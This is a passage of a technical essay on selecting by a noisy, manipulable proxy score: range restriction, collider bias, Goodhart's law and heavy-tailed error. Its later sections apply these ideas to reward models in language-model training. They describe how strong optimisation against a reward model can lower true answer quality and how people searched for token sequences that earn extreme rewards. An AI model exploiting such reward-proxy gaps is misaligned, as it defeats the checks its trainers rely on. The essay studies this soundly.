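Callbacks show how employers treated the letters, which is only indirect evidence of how informative the letters were. Galdin and Silbert provide more direct evidence with their job-completion results. They also simulated a market in which written applications carry no information about ability. In that simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often than before ChatGPT, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Both datasets end by mid-2024, and writing tools have improved a great deal since.

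Using AI to read job applications adds another source of error. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports that AI evaluators prefer letters from particular models regardless of the candidate's quality. Two equally good applicants could therefore get different scores because they used different writing tools.

### Relying less on a score that people can manipulate

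Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, argue that a selector should sometimes commit to using a score less than the data seem to justify. In their model the selector doesn't accept or reject people but gives each one an amount, such as a scholarship, and wants that amount to match the person's target. The amount rises by β for each extra point of score. People respond by raising their scores, and some are better at it than others:

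U = V + mβγ

Here γ is a person's ability to game the score and m is how easy the score is to manipulate. The error now depends on the selector's rule, because a larger β makes gaming more worthwhile, which adds noise to the score.

Suppose V and γ are uncorrelated, each with variance 1, and m is 1. Noise inflation is then 1 + β². If averages are set aside, the amount given misses the target by β²γ − (1 − β)V, so the expected squared miss is

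(1 − β)² + β⁴

A selector who ignores gaming would set β to 1, since without gaming the score equals the target. Noise inflation then becomes 2, as in the running example, and the expected squared miss is 1, the same as from giving everyone the average amount.

A more careful selector notices the gaming, re-estimates how well scores predict targets, adjusts the rule, and repeats this until the rule stops changing. The process settles where β = 1/(1 + β²), at about 0.68, with an expected squared miss of 0.318. A lower β, about 0.59, minimises the expected squared miss, at 0.289.

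At β = 0.68, the rule already makes the best use of the scores people produce, so lowering β slightly barely reduces accuracy. But it immediately reduces gaming and makes the scores more informative. In this example, the improvement is about 9%.

The drawback is that a β of 0.59 looks too low once people have responded to it, because their scores are then reliable enough to justify 0.74. A selector who raises β brings the gaming back, so the gain depends on people believing that β will stay at 0.59.

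Whether underusing a score helps depends partly on the selector's market power. A large search engine can change how much websites manipulate their pages by changing its ranking rule. One college among many can do little to change how much applicants prepare for a common test, so if it underuses the scores, it mostly makes its own decisions worse. Frankel and Kartik suggest that a government might intervene in such a market.

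The argument requires that people differ in gaming ability or that something else removes information, such as a maximum score that many people reach. If everyone gamed equally well and there were no maximum, all scores would rise by the same amount and the selector could subtract it. The conclusion can also reverse if the selector values what gaming involves. Studying for a test may teach something useful, and a firm may benefit directly from the extra work employees do to impress it. In the numerical example, a selector who puts more than about 38% of the weight on gaming ability and the rest on V should make the rule steeper than the one that repeated adjustment reaches.

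Frankel and Kartik prove their result for rules in which the reward rises linearly with the score. A cut-off is different because the reward jumps from nothing to its full amount at a single score. Making the chance of acceptance rise gradually with the score would reduce what a candidate just below the cut-off gains from a few extra points, but their proof doesn't establish that this would improve selection.

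## What happens to the target and the error among accepted items

A cut-off on the proxy score affects the target's spread only to the extent that the score predicts the target, so the target's spread narrows less than the score's. In the running example, accepting 10% of candidates leaves 17% of the score's variance but 58% of the target's.

### How much the target narrows

When target and proxy score are jointly normal with mean 0, the average target of candidates with a given score lies on a straight line:

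E[V | U = u] = bu, where b = Cov(U, V)/Var(U)

The regression slope b is the expected rise in the target for each extra point of score. With independent error, b equals ρ², which is one half in the running example.

Actual targets scatter around this line. The lecture notes *Bivariate Normal Distribution* give the variance of that scatter as Var(V)(1 − ρ²), the same at every score. The target therefore splits into two parts:

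V = bU + R

R is the part of the target that the score doesn't predict, and it is independent of U. The selector chooses by U alone, so R varies as much among accepted items as among all candidates. The variance of bU, which was ρ²Var(V), falls to kρ²Var(V). Adding the two parts gives

Var(V | accepted) = Var(V)[1 − ρ²(1 − k)]

When ρ² is 0.5 and k is 0.17, the target keeps 58% of its variance. Its standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.76, while the score's falls from 1.41 to 0.58, so the target, which varied less than the score in the whole pool, varies more among accepted items.

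However strict the cut-off, the target's variance can't fall below Var(V)(1 − ρ²), the variance of R. This minimum is much lower when the score is accurate. For New York's admissions test, ρ² is 0.95 if the target is the tested skill. If one cut-off admitted the top 15% of normally distributed scores, the scores would keep 19% of their variance and the skill would keep 24%.

Animal breeders know this loss of target variance as part of the Bulmer effect. Their target is an animal's breeding value, the genetic merit it can pass on, and their proxy is a prediction of that value from records or genetic markers. *Response to genomic selection* (Van Grevenhof, Van Arendonk and Bijma, 2012) uses the same formula. In one of its examples, breeders select the top 5% of animals by a prediction that correlates at 0.8 with true breeding value. The selected parents keep 14% of the variance in predicted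 values and, by the formula, 45% of the variance in true values.

### Why weak targets come with large errors

In the running example, the target and the error each have a variance of 0.58 among accepted items. If they were still independent, their sum would have a variance of 1.17. The accepted scores have a variance of only 0.34, because target and error now tend to offset each other. For independent normal V and X,

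Cov(V, X | accepted) = −(1 − k) × Var(V)Var(X)/Var(U)

The covariance between target and error among accepted items is about −0.415. Adding twice this covariance to the two variances gives the variance of the score, 0.58 + 0.58 − 0.83 ≈ 0.34. Dividing the covariance by 0.58 gives a correlation of −0.71 between target and error. This matches the size of the original correlation between score and target only because the acceptance rate happens to be 10%.

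The negative correlation arises because the lower an item's target, the larger the error it needs to reach the bar. The average error is 2.21 among accepted items with a target of 0 and 0.68 among those with a target of 2. About one accepted item in twenty has a target below the average of the whole pool, and all of these were accepted only because their errors were more than 1.81.

Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, after a problem Berkson (1946) described in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*. Two unrelated illnesses can seem connected among hospital patients, because either illness can bring a person into hospital. Epidemiologists also call this collider bias. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a prestigious school that selects on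 both academic and sporting ability. The two abilities are almost unrelated in the population but strongly correlated among the school's pupils.

The same effect occurs in psychiatric questionnaires, where a depression score is the sum of many symptom ratings. *The proportion of non-depressed subjects in a study sample* explains that choosing people with high totals lowers the correlations between symptoms and can make them negative. Those correlations start out positive because symptoms tend to occur together. In the running example, target and error start out uncorrelated, so any decrease makes their correlation negative.

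Whether target and error are correlated among accepted items, and in which direction, depends on the selection rule. Griffith and colleagues note that two unrelated causes of selection stay unrelated among the selected items if their effects on the chance of selection multiply exactly. This happens when the chance of acceptance is proportional to an exponential of the score, since e^(V+X) = e^V × e^X. If exam scores followed the running example, target and error would have a positive correlation of about 0.4 among pupils at the school that admits its top 1% and fills an equal number of places by lottery.

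### The size of the selection gap

The accepted items' average score splits between target and error in proportion to their variances. Since selection raises the mean score by λ√Var(U), the selection gap is

E[X | accepted] = (1 − ρ²)λ√Var(U)

and the average target is the remaining ρ²λ√Var(U). In the running example the average accepted score is 2.48, of which 1.24 is target and 1.24 is error. With a noise inflation of 4, only a quarter of the accepted average would be target.

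If the New York test had a single cut-off that admitted the top 15%, and given an estimated standard deviation of 91 points, admitted students would average about 141 points above the mean. If the target is the tested skill, roughly 7 of those points would be error. The error would be larger for a target that the test measures less directly, such as high school grades.

Among accepted items, the expected error at a score of u is (1 − b)u, so the highest scores overstate their targets the most. In the running example, the expected error is 0.91 for an item at the bar of 1.81 and 1.65 for an item at 3.29, a score that one accepted item in ten exceeds. A selector who knows b can correct for this by multiplying each score by b, but the correction doesn't change the ranking.

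### The correlation among accepted items

Selection also weakens the correlation between the score and the target. Among accepted items the covariance of U and V is bkVar(U), because R is independent of the score. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

r = ρ√k/√(1 − ρ² + ρ²k)

where r is the correlation among accepted items. Aitkin derived the correlation for a normal pair with a cut-off on one variable in a 1964 paper, using Mills' ratio, which is 1/λ in the notation used here. Psychologists call the weakening range restriction.

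A different form makes its size easier to understand. Let ε² be the variance of the error divided by that of the target, so that ρ² = 1/(1 + ε²). Then

r² = k/(k + ε²) = 1/(1 + ε²/k)

A cut-off therefore lowers the correlation exactly as much as dividing the error variance by k would in the whole pool. At a 10% acceptance rate, this is equivalent to multiplying the error variance by almost six.

In the running example, ε is 1 and the results are:

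| Acceptance rate | Share of target variance left | Average target (equal to the selection gap) | Correlation of target and error | Correlation of score and target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.68 | 0.56 | −0.47 | 0.52 |
| 20% | 0.61 | 0.99 | −0.64 | 0.42 |
| 10% | 0.58 | 1.24 | −0.71 | 0.38 |
| 1% | 0.55 | 1.88 | −0.82 | 0.30 |
| 0.1% | 0.53 | 2.38 | −0.87 | 0.25 |

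The squared correlation is the share of the target's variance that the score accounts for. It is 50% in the whole pool and about 14% among the top tenth.

### Goodhart's law as a falling correlation

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use this correlation to define Goodhart's law. They write the measure M (U here) as a goal G (V) plus a discrepancy ξ (X). They then select the top share α of items by M and examine the correlation between M and G among them as α approaches zero. They call the result a weak Goodhart's law if the correlation becomes close to zero, and a strong one if it becomes negative.

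Their Theorem 2 covers a normal goal with independent normal discrepancy. With p for the acceptance rate and 2π written out, the theorem is

r ≈ 1/(ε√(2 ln(1/p) − ln ln(1/p²) − ln 2π))

as p approaches zero. The restricted-correlation formula leads to the same result. At a very high bar, k is tiny compared with ε², so r² = k/(k + ε²) becomes approximately k/ε². Since k is then close to 1/a², where a is the cut-off in standard deviations, r is close to 1/(εa). The expression under the theorem's square root is an approximation of a² in terms of the acceptance rate. It comes from solving ln(1/p) ≈ a²/2 + ln(a√(2π)) for a² and replacing the a inside the logarithm by √(2 ln(1/p)).

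The theorem describes extreme selection and is inaccurate at ordinary acceptance rates. In the running example, it gives a correlation of 0.33 at a 0.1% acceptance rate, where the exact value is 0.25. At 10% it gives 0.90, which is higher than the correlation before any selection.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the normal case a very weak Goodhart's law because the correlation falls slowly. In the running example, the correlation is still 0.18 when the selector accepts one candidate in a million. It would fall to 0.10 only if the selector accepted about one candidate in 4 × 10²¹.

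They also suggest, as a rough guide, that Goodhart's law does not hold as long as α stays above e^(−1/(2ε²)). This threshold is 61% in the running example and about 1% for a score with an initial correlation of 0.95. The correlation falls gradually, with no sudden change at the threshold. In the running example, it has already fallen from 0.71 to 0.55 when 61% of items are accepted.

### Whether a lower correlation means a worse proxy

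In the normal case, selection continues to improve the target even as the correlation falls towards zero. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the weak regime as one in which the correlation falls towards zero and "optimization becomes useless". That is true of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's case of a bounded target with exponential error, where the average target stops rising.

The regression slope explains why. Among accepted items it is

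Cov(U, V | accepted)/Var(U | accepted) = bkVar(U)/(kVar(U)) = b

The k cancels, so the slope is the same as in the whole pool. In the running example, an extra point of score predicts an extra half point of target among all candidates, the top tenth and the top thousandth. The correlation falls because the accepted scores span a narrower range while the scatter around the regression line stays the same. An American Mathematical Society column quotes a footnote explaining that cutting off part of one variable's range lowers its correlations with other variables but doesn't systematically change the slope.

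This holds for predicting the target from the score, but not for predicting the score from the target. Among all candidates, the score rises by one point on average for each additional point of target. Among the top tenth by score, the fitted slope is only 0.29, because candidates with lower targets needed larger errors to be accepted.

The average target also keeps rising as the bar goes up. Raising the bar by a small amount raises the average accepted score by 1 − k times that amount, and the average target by b(1 − k) times it. In the running example, the gain in target per point of bar is 0.32 when half the candidates are accepted, 0.42 at 10% and 0.47 at 0.1%. Each point therefore adds most to the average target where the correlation among the accepted items is lowest. But fewer candidates clear a higher bar, and each tenfold cut in the share accepted adds less than the one before. Going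 from 10% to 1% adds 0.64 to the average target, and going from 1% to 0.1% adds 0.50.

In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's plot for normal variables, the expected goal rises steadily as selection tightens. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call Goodhart's law benign in cases like this, where the correlation goes to zero but the expected goal still goes to its maximum, or grows without limit if the goal is normal. They describe the correlation as only a first check and recommend looking at the expected goal as well.

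Majka and El-Mhamdi also allow error and target to be correlated before selection. If they are jointly normal, the correlation between score and target among accepted items still goes to zero as the bar rises. The slope becomes

b = (Var(V) + Cov(V, X))/Var(U)

and, at a very high bar c, the average target is about bc. They prove this for a target with more variance than the error, which guarantees a positive slope. If the error varies more and is negatively related to the target, b can be negative, and selecting on the score then lowers the average target. But the score and target would have been negatively correlated among all candidates too, so selection would not have turned a good proxy into a bad one.

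Ranking proxies by the correlation between score and target among accepted items can put them in the wrong order, even at the same high bar c. Suppose the target has variance 1, the error has variance 0.5, and their covariance is −0.3, 0 or 0.3. The average target among accepted items is then about 0.78c, 0.67c or 0.62c, while the correlation is about 1.0/c, 1.7/c or 2.9/c. The proxy with the lowest correlation therefore gives the highest average target. This happens because a negative covariance reduces the variance of the score, so fewer candidates reach the bar.

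If the selector accepts the top 10% under each proxy instead, the average targets are 1.29, 1.43 and 1.57, in the same order as the correlations. At a fixed acceptance rate the average target is ρλ√Var(V), so a higher original correlation always gives a better accepted group. A lower correlation at a 1% acceptance rate than at 10% doesn't mean that a proxy has stopped working.

The argument from the slope assumes that the line relating expected target to score stays straight at high scores. This is true for normal variables, but with some heavy-tailed errors the line flattens or even turns downwards. A low correlation among accepted items can occur in both cases, so a selector needs the slope to distinguish them. The slope is harder to estimate when the range of scores is narrow. With 100 accepted items from the running example's top tenth, its standard error would be about 0.12, compared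 with 0.05 for 100 items from the whole pool.

### Ranking the accepted items

The lost correlation still matters to a selector who has to choose among the accepted items. In the running example, if two candidates are drawn at random from the whole pool, the one with the higher score has the better target 75% of the time. If both are drawn from the accepted items, this falls to a little over 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

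Large differences in score still help predict which item has the better target. About 77% of the time, an item with a score of 3.29 has a better target than one exactly at the bar. But few pairs of accepted items differ that much in score, and most of the differences between their targets come from R, which the score doesn't predict.

The score can therefore be good at separating accepted candidates from rejected ones but poor at ranking the accepted ones. According to *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, the psychologist Cyril Burt called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an exam's value for selection by how well it ranks the people selected.

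A score will not necessarily rank the accepted items as well as it ranked the whole pool. *Reliability of pedigree-based and genomic evaluations in selected populations* (Gorjanc, Bijma and Hickey, 2015) examines this problem in animal breeding. Breeders often report a prediction's reliability as one minus the ratio of its error variance to the genetic variance of the unselected population. But the gain from further selection depends on the squared correlation between predicted and true genetic values among the current candidates. The two measures agree until selection reduces the genetic variance.

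In the running example, the variance of the target around its prediction is 0.5 both before and after selection, but the total variance of the target falls from 1 to 0.58. Reliability is 1 minus the ratio of the first variance to the second, so it falls from 0.5 to about 0.14 among accepted items.

Gorjanc and colleagues simulated cattle-like populations in which breeders repeatedly selected parents on predicted breeding values. For predictions based only on pedigree, the conventional measure greatly overstated how well breeders could choose among the descendants, because those predictions relied on information about the parents that breeders had already used to select them. The overstatement was smaller for predictions that included new information about the animals themselves.

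## Scores whose spread does not narrow

Raising the acceptance threshold always narrows the spread of accepted scores when the scores are normally distributed. With other distributions, the spread can stay the same or grow. The outcome depends on how far accepted scores typically exceed the threshold. The same property of the error's distribution affects whether stricter selection still improves the target.

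### The exact condition

Let S(t), the survival function, be the share of candidates who score above t. Among those candidates, let m(t), the mean excess, be the average amount by which their scores exceed t, and let v(t) be the variance of their scores.

When the selector raises the bar slightly, the candidates who drop out have scores at the old bar, a distance m below the accepted group's mean. Removing a small share δ of a group at that distance changes the group's variance by about δ(v − m²). If f is the density of all candidates' scores, the share lost per unit of bar is f/S, so

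v′(t) = (f(t)/S(t)) × (v(t) − m(t)²)

Raising the cutoff therefore narrows the spread as long as the accepted scores' standard deviation is smaller than their mean excess over the cutoff. In the running example, the standard deviation is 0.41 and the mean excess is 0.47, both in units of the whole pool's standard deviation.

The condition can also be written in terms of S alone, by integrating it twice from the bar upwards:

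S₁(t) = ∫ₜ^∞ S(x) dx and S₂(t) = ∫ₜ^∞ S₁(x) dx

Integration by parts gives m = S₁/S and v + m² = 2S₂/S, so v ≤ m² is equivalent to S × S₂ ≤ S₁². The second derivative of ln S₂ is (S × S₂ − S₁²)/S₂², so the inequality holds exactly where this derivative is zero or negative. For a score with finite variance, the variance above the bar therefore never increases as the bar rises if and only if S₂ is log-concave.

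*A Partial Order on Uncertainty and Information* (Chen, 2011) proves the equivalent theorem for scores below an upper limit and credits the case with no lower limit to Burdett (1996). Reversing the sign of the score turns Burdett's case into the condition above. Chen also gives a condition for a lower limit, but the printed integral has F(x) where it should have F(y).

A more serious problem with Chen's simpler test is that it does not guarantee that the spread narrows as the bar rises. The test requires only that the share of candidates below each score be a log-concave function of the score, which guarantees narrowing when an upper limit is lowered. Pareto-distributed scores pass the test, yet the spread among accepted candidates grows as the bar rises.

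A log-concave density is enough in both directions. If f is log-concave, the ratio f(t + s)/f(t) never rises with t, for any fixed distance s. Integrating this ratio over all s gives S/f, which also never rises, so f/S never falls. Since f/S is minus the slope of ln S, the survival function S is log-concave. Applying the same argument to S shows that S₁ is log-concave, and applying it to S₁ shows that S₂ is too.

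If the density is log-convex, meaning that its logarithm curves upward, and the scores have no upper limit, every step of the argument reverses and the variance above the bar never falls as the bar rises. *The Empirical Content of the Roy Model* (Heckman and Honoré, 1990) uses both the log-concave and log-convex cases to study how workers' choice of occupation affects the spread of skills and earnings.

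### Normal, exponential and Pareto scores

The normal density is log-concave, so raising the bar always narrows the spread of the accepted scores. An exponential score is the boundary case. Its survival function is e^(−λt), and integrating that twice divides it by λ², so ln S₂ is a straight line. The accepted scores have a mean excess of 1/λ and a variance of 1/λ² at every bar.

A Pareto score has a minimum t₀ and a survival function of (t₀/t)^α, where α is the tail exponent. The scores above t follow the same distribution with t as the new minimum, so distances between them grow in proportion to t. For α > 2, which the variance needs to be finite,

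v(t) = αt²/((α − 1)²(α − 2))

and the mean excess is t/(α − 1). The standard deviation is always larger than the mean excess, by a factor of √(α/(α − 2)). In terms of the acceptance rate, k = p^(−2/α).

| Acceptance rate | k, normal | k, exponential | k, Pareto with α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.363 | 1 | 1.59 |
| 10% | 0.169 | 1 | 4.64 |
| 1% | 0.097 | 1 | 21.5 |

The logarithm of a Pareto score follows a shifted exponential distribution, so on a log scale k would be 1 in every row of the last column.

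The chapter *Limited Dependent Variables* in Greene's econometrics textbook states as a general result that truncation reduces variance. This is true of the chapter's uniform and normal examples, but not of its fitted income distribution when incomes are measured in dollars.

### A spread that shrinks and then grows

A score can combine a well-behaved target with a heavy-tailed error. Suppose the target is normal with variance 1, as in the running example, but the independent error now has density

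(2/π)/(1 + x²)²

This is Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to have variance 1. The correlation between score and target is still 0.71 among all candidates, but the error's tail now falls off as 1/x³. Numerical integration gives:

| Bar | Acceptance rate | k | Average target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 35% | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 21% | 0.46 | 1.06 |
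| 2 | 6.3% | 0.79 | 1.37 |
| 3 | 1.6% | 1.94 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 0.11% | 12.0 | 0.56 |

The spread is narrowest when the selector accepts a little over a third of candidates. As the bar rises further, the spread grows, but it stays below the whole pool's spread until the selector accepts only a few per cent. Checking only whether k is below 1 would miss the early part of this growth.

The average target among the accepted items peaks at about 1.40, when the selector accepts about 3% of the pool. As the bar rises further, the average falls back towards zero, the average of the whole pool. At a very high bar c, it is roughly 3/c.

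For a normal target with mean 0 and variance 1, and any independent error with a density, the average target has a simple formula. Because −vφ(v) is the slope of the normal density, integration by parts gives

E[V | U ≥ c] = f(c)/S(c)

where f and S describe the proxy score. If this ratio never fell above some bar, S would be log-concave there and the spread could not grow. Under these assumptions, a spread that grows with the bar therefore guarantees that the average target falls somewhere higher up. In the example the spread starts to grow at an acceptance rate of about 35%, long before the target peaks.

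### Why the correlation can turn negative

Besides the normal case, El-Mhamdi and Hoang study distributions for which the correlation between score and target among accepted items can fall to zero or become negative. This happens because of how far different items score above the acceptance threshold.

An item with target g needs an error of at least c − g to reach a bar at c. If it is accepted, its score exceeds the bar on average by the error's mean excess above c − g. With normal errors, the mean excess shrinks as the required error grows, so accepted items with low targets overshoot least and the correlation between target and score stays positive. With exponential errors, all accepted items that needed a positive error overshoot by the same average amount. With power-law errors, the mean excess grows with the required error, so accepted items with low targets overshoot most.

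The exponential theorem assumes a target spread evenly between 0 and 1. Once the bar reaches 1, every accepted item must have a positive error, and how far its score exceeds the bar is independent of its target. The correlation between score and target among accepted items is therefore exactly zero, and raising the bar further changes neither their average target nor the variance of their scores. If target and error have equal variances, the bar reaches 1 at an acceptance rate of 28%. From then on, the average target is 0.74 and k is one half. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's formula gives 87% instead, because it misplaces a factor of √12 when converting the error's variance.

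For power-law error, they assume the same target and an error density proportional to x^(−β) above a minimum η, with β > 3. At a bar c of at least 1 + η, the average score of accepted items with target g is

c + (c − g)/(β − 2)

This falls as g rises, so the correlation is negative. For very small errors, the correlation can be as low as about −1/2 when β is near 4. As selection tightens further, it returns towards zero because the errors become so large that differences in the target hardly affect the scores. The average target rises and then falls back to 0.5, the average of all candidates.

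El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb for the power-law case is that accepting a smaller share than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and target. They give this limit as about 49% for a correlation of 0.9, though the formula gives 48.4%, and 14% for a correlation of 0.99. The rule doesn't apply to normal errors, for which accepting a smaller share keeps improving the average target.

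Even with power-law error, the rule is too cautious because it leaves out a constant. With ρ = 0.9 and β = 4, the correlation turns negative only when the selector accepts fewer than about a quarter of candidates. The average target peaks at 0.89 when the selector accepts about 12%, compared with 0.74 at 49%, so a selector who followed the rule would give up much of the available gain.

When target and error both follow power laws, the correlation among accepted items approaches 1 if the target's tail is heavier and 0 if the error's tail is heavier. El-Mhamdi and Hoang state that in the second case the correlation is negative near the limit, but the constant in their formula has the required sign only if the tail exponents differ by more than 1. With a smaller difference, the correlation approaches 0 from above.

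### When strong selection brings no gain

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a more general result about the average target. Their Theorem 5 assumes that error and target are independent and that the target has a finite mean. It also requires two things of the tails:

- The error is subexponential. Roughly, when the sum of two independent errors is very large, almost all of it comes from one of them.
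- The target's tail is lighter than the error's by more than a factor of t. In symbols, t^q × P(V > t)/P(X > t) goes to zero for some q > 1.

The average target value of accepted items then returns to the average of all candidates as the bar rises without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart".

An item can clear a very high bar with a huge error and an ordinary target, with a huge target, or with a large amount of both. Nearly all accepted items have a huge error, because the target's lighter tail makes a huge target much rarer than a huge error, and two large values together are rarer still. The error's tail is so flat at that height that a slightly better target barely improves an item's chance of acceptance, so the accepted targets look like those of the whole pool.

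"Catastrophic" here means no better than choosing at random. Selection can't do worse than that when the error is independent of the target. Among items with any given error x, the accepted ones are those whose target is at least c − x, so their average target is at least the overall average.

Theorem 6 covers light tails, where P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows, as it does for normal errors. The average target then rises without limit, provided that the target has a finite mean and no upper bound. Exponential errors don't meet the tail condition because their ratio is constant.

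*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) derives the expected value of a target with an upper bound when the score is extremely high. With normal error, it approaches the best possible value. With heavy-tailed error, it returns to the average of all candidates. With Laplace error, which has exponential tails on both sides, it approaches a value between the two. Suppose that 30% of answers are right, that a right answer adds 1 to the score, and that the Laplace error has scale 1. A very high score then multiplies the odds that an answer is right by e, or about 2.72. This raises the chance that it is right to 54%, the most that any score can give.

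Log-concavity also determines whether a higher score can lower the expected target. Gui and colleagues prove that it never does, for every bounded target independent of the error, if and only if the error's density is log-concave.

Their result also applies to El-Mhamdi and Hoang's computations with a bounded target and log-normal error. In these, the average target appeared to rise, fall and then rise again to a new high, though El-Mhamdi and Hoang were unsure how reliable the numbers were. Because log-normal error is heavy-tailed, the average must eventually return to that of the whole pool, so any second rise is temporary.

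### Error that depends on the target

The strongest objection to these theorems is that real errors are seldom independent of the target. A grader who judges ordinary essays well may be fooled by a persuasive but wrong essay, and the features that fool the grader may also make the essay worse. Kwa and colleagues accept that independence "seems to be violated in practice". Gao, Schulman and Hilton had earlier found that strong selection on small reward models, which are trained to score answers as people would, lowers the true quality of answers. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured seemed to have light tails, so they think this drop in quality probably comes from dependence between error and quality.

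Dependence can do harm even if the error averages zero at every value of the target. Kwa and colleagues give an example with a standard normal target. The error is normal with variance 4 when the target is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Items with mediocre targets then reach a high bar far more easily than items with excellent ones. The average target approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0, but among the items with errors, those with targets near 1 have the best chance of reaching the bar.)

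Gui and colleagues generalise this to normal errors whose variance depends on a bounded target. At extreme scores, the expected target approaches the value where the error variance is largest. If the worst items have the most variable errors, selecting strongly on the score gives worse results than choosing at random. In one of their simulations where selection failed, the score still ranked pairs of items correctly 83% of the time.

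When the proxy's error has heavy tails, raising the acceptance threshold can lower the average target value of the accepted items without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where this happens even though the error has mean zero and the same variance at every target value. In their case, the error's tail is heavier for worse target values.

Another simulation models a recommender system whose designers underestimate how strongly past recommendations shape a user's tastes. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the designers' measure correlated at 0.8 with user satisfaction. The algorithm that scored highest on the measure achieved a satisfaction of 986, compared with 56,539 for the most satisfying candidate.

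Majka and El-Mhamdi study a target that follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and an error that tends to be larger when the target is smaller. Over all candidates, the error follows a Pareto distribution with minimum η and tail exponent b − 1. At a very high bar c, the average target is about

(η/c)^(b−1)

so it falls to zero, its lowest possible value. Majka and El-Mhamdi point out that it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, which seems to contradict the usual warning about heavy tails. But their comparison holds the bar fixed. At a very high bar the acceptance rate is also about (η/c)^(b−1), so accepting the top 1% gives an average target of about 0.01 whatever the value of b. The weight of the tail makes almost no difference at a fixed acceptance rate, and the harm comes from the dependence.

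### The tails of learned reward models

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores and Starling's scores for Llama's text looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, because an outlier in one plot could indicate a heavy tail. They also searched for token sequences that would earn extreme rewards, but found only modest rewards.

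These are the tails of the whole score, not of the error. A light-tailed score usually implies a light-tailed error, but Kwa and colleagues note that a heavy-tailed error and a heavy-tailed target can cancel. If the error is hugely positive exactly where the target is hugely negative, the score can still have light tails.

More recent measurements also suggest light tails. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examines scores from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B on partial solutions to competition mathematics problems. The full distributions were skewed and often had several peaks, but a normal curve fitted the top 20% of scores well in all the examples shown. This fit helps predict somewhat higher scores, but it can't rule out a rare kind of error that did not appear in the sample.

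In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) compared the scores of right and wrong answers. They used six reward models to score 10,000 answers to each problem, across 2,878 pairings of a problem with a model that answered it. Right answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. If both groups' scores are normally distributed and the wrong answers' scores have the larger variance, most answers above a high enough score are wrong.

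Tail estimates are easy to get wrong. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, tested them on toxicity scores for text from four language models. The paper's tail index is positive for heavy tails and zero for exponential-type tails, including those of the normal distribution. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's input seemed to raise the index by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 requires at least 1,570 scores above the tail threshold for each model, or about 31,400 prompts if 5% of scores exceed the threshold.

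The scale of the score caused a second false alarm. Toxicity scores are probabilities between 0 and 1, and on that scale the estimated indices were about 0.9 to 1.2, which would mean very heavy tails. After Zhou converted the probabilities to log-odds and looked further into the tail, the estimates fell to between −0.18 and 0. *Best-of-Tails* (2026), which adjusts selection to the reward tail for each prompt, also transforms its rewards. They lie between 0 and 1, so it estimates the tail of 1/(1 − reward). That shows how the rewards approach 1, not whether the original error is heavy-tailed.

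### Failure to narrow as a warning sign

A spread that grows with the bar is good evidence that the score has a heavier tail than a normal distribution. It can be a sign of failure, if the tail comes from the error, or of exceptional candidates, if the tail comes from the target. The source of the tail can't be identified from the scores alone. Suppose the target and error swap distributions in the earlier mixed example, so that the target is heavy-tailed and the error is normal. Every score has the same probability as before, and k is still 12 at a bar of 6, but the average target of accepted items is now 8.2 instead of 0.56.

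A selector who knows that the target is roughly normal or has an upper limit has more reason to suspect the error. In fields such as finance, where real outcomes are heavy-tailed, a growing spread is much weaker evidence of a problem.

Nor does a narrowing spread show that selection is working. Suppose half of all answers are right, with normal scores of mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the wrong answers have normal scores of mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Raising the bar changes the accepted group as follows:

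| Bar | Acceptance rate | Variance of accepted scores | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2.75 | 50% |
| 0 | 67% | 0.96 | 63% |
| 2 | 16% | 0.57 | 50% |
| 4 | 1.2% | 0.45 | 6% |

The spread narrows at every step, even as the selector ends up with almost nothing but wrong answers.

Gui and colleagues tested a related warning sign on 13 reward models and five tasks. In six of the 65 combinations, all in programming, the top-scoring eighth of answers were right less often than answers in general. The researchers then tested which measures could predict where limiting the number of candidates would improve the result. They rated each measure by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen case where the limit helped above one where it didn't, so guessing would have a rating of 0.5. The spread of the top scores had a rating of 0.355, with a 95% interval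 from 0.13 to 0.59. The accuracy of the top-scoring answers had a rating of 0.98, and the score's general accuracy at ranking answers had 0.97. The limit clearly helped in only nine cases, but the result does not support using spread alone as a warning sign.

Estimates of the spread are also unreliable when tails are heavy. For a Pareto score with a tail exponent of 4 or less, the sample variance has infinite variance, so one extreme score can make the spread seem to jump, and a sample without one can make it seem to narrow even when the true variance is growing. A ceiling on the score is a separate cause of narrowing.

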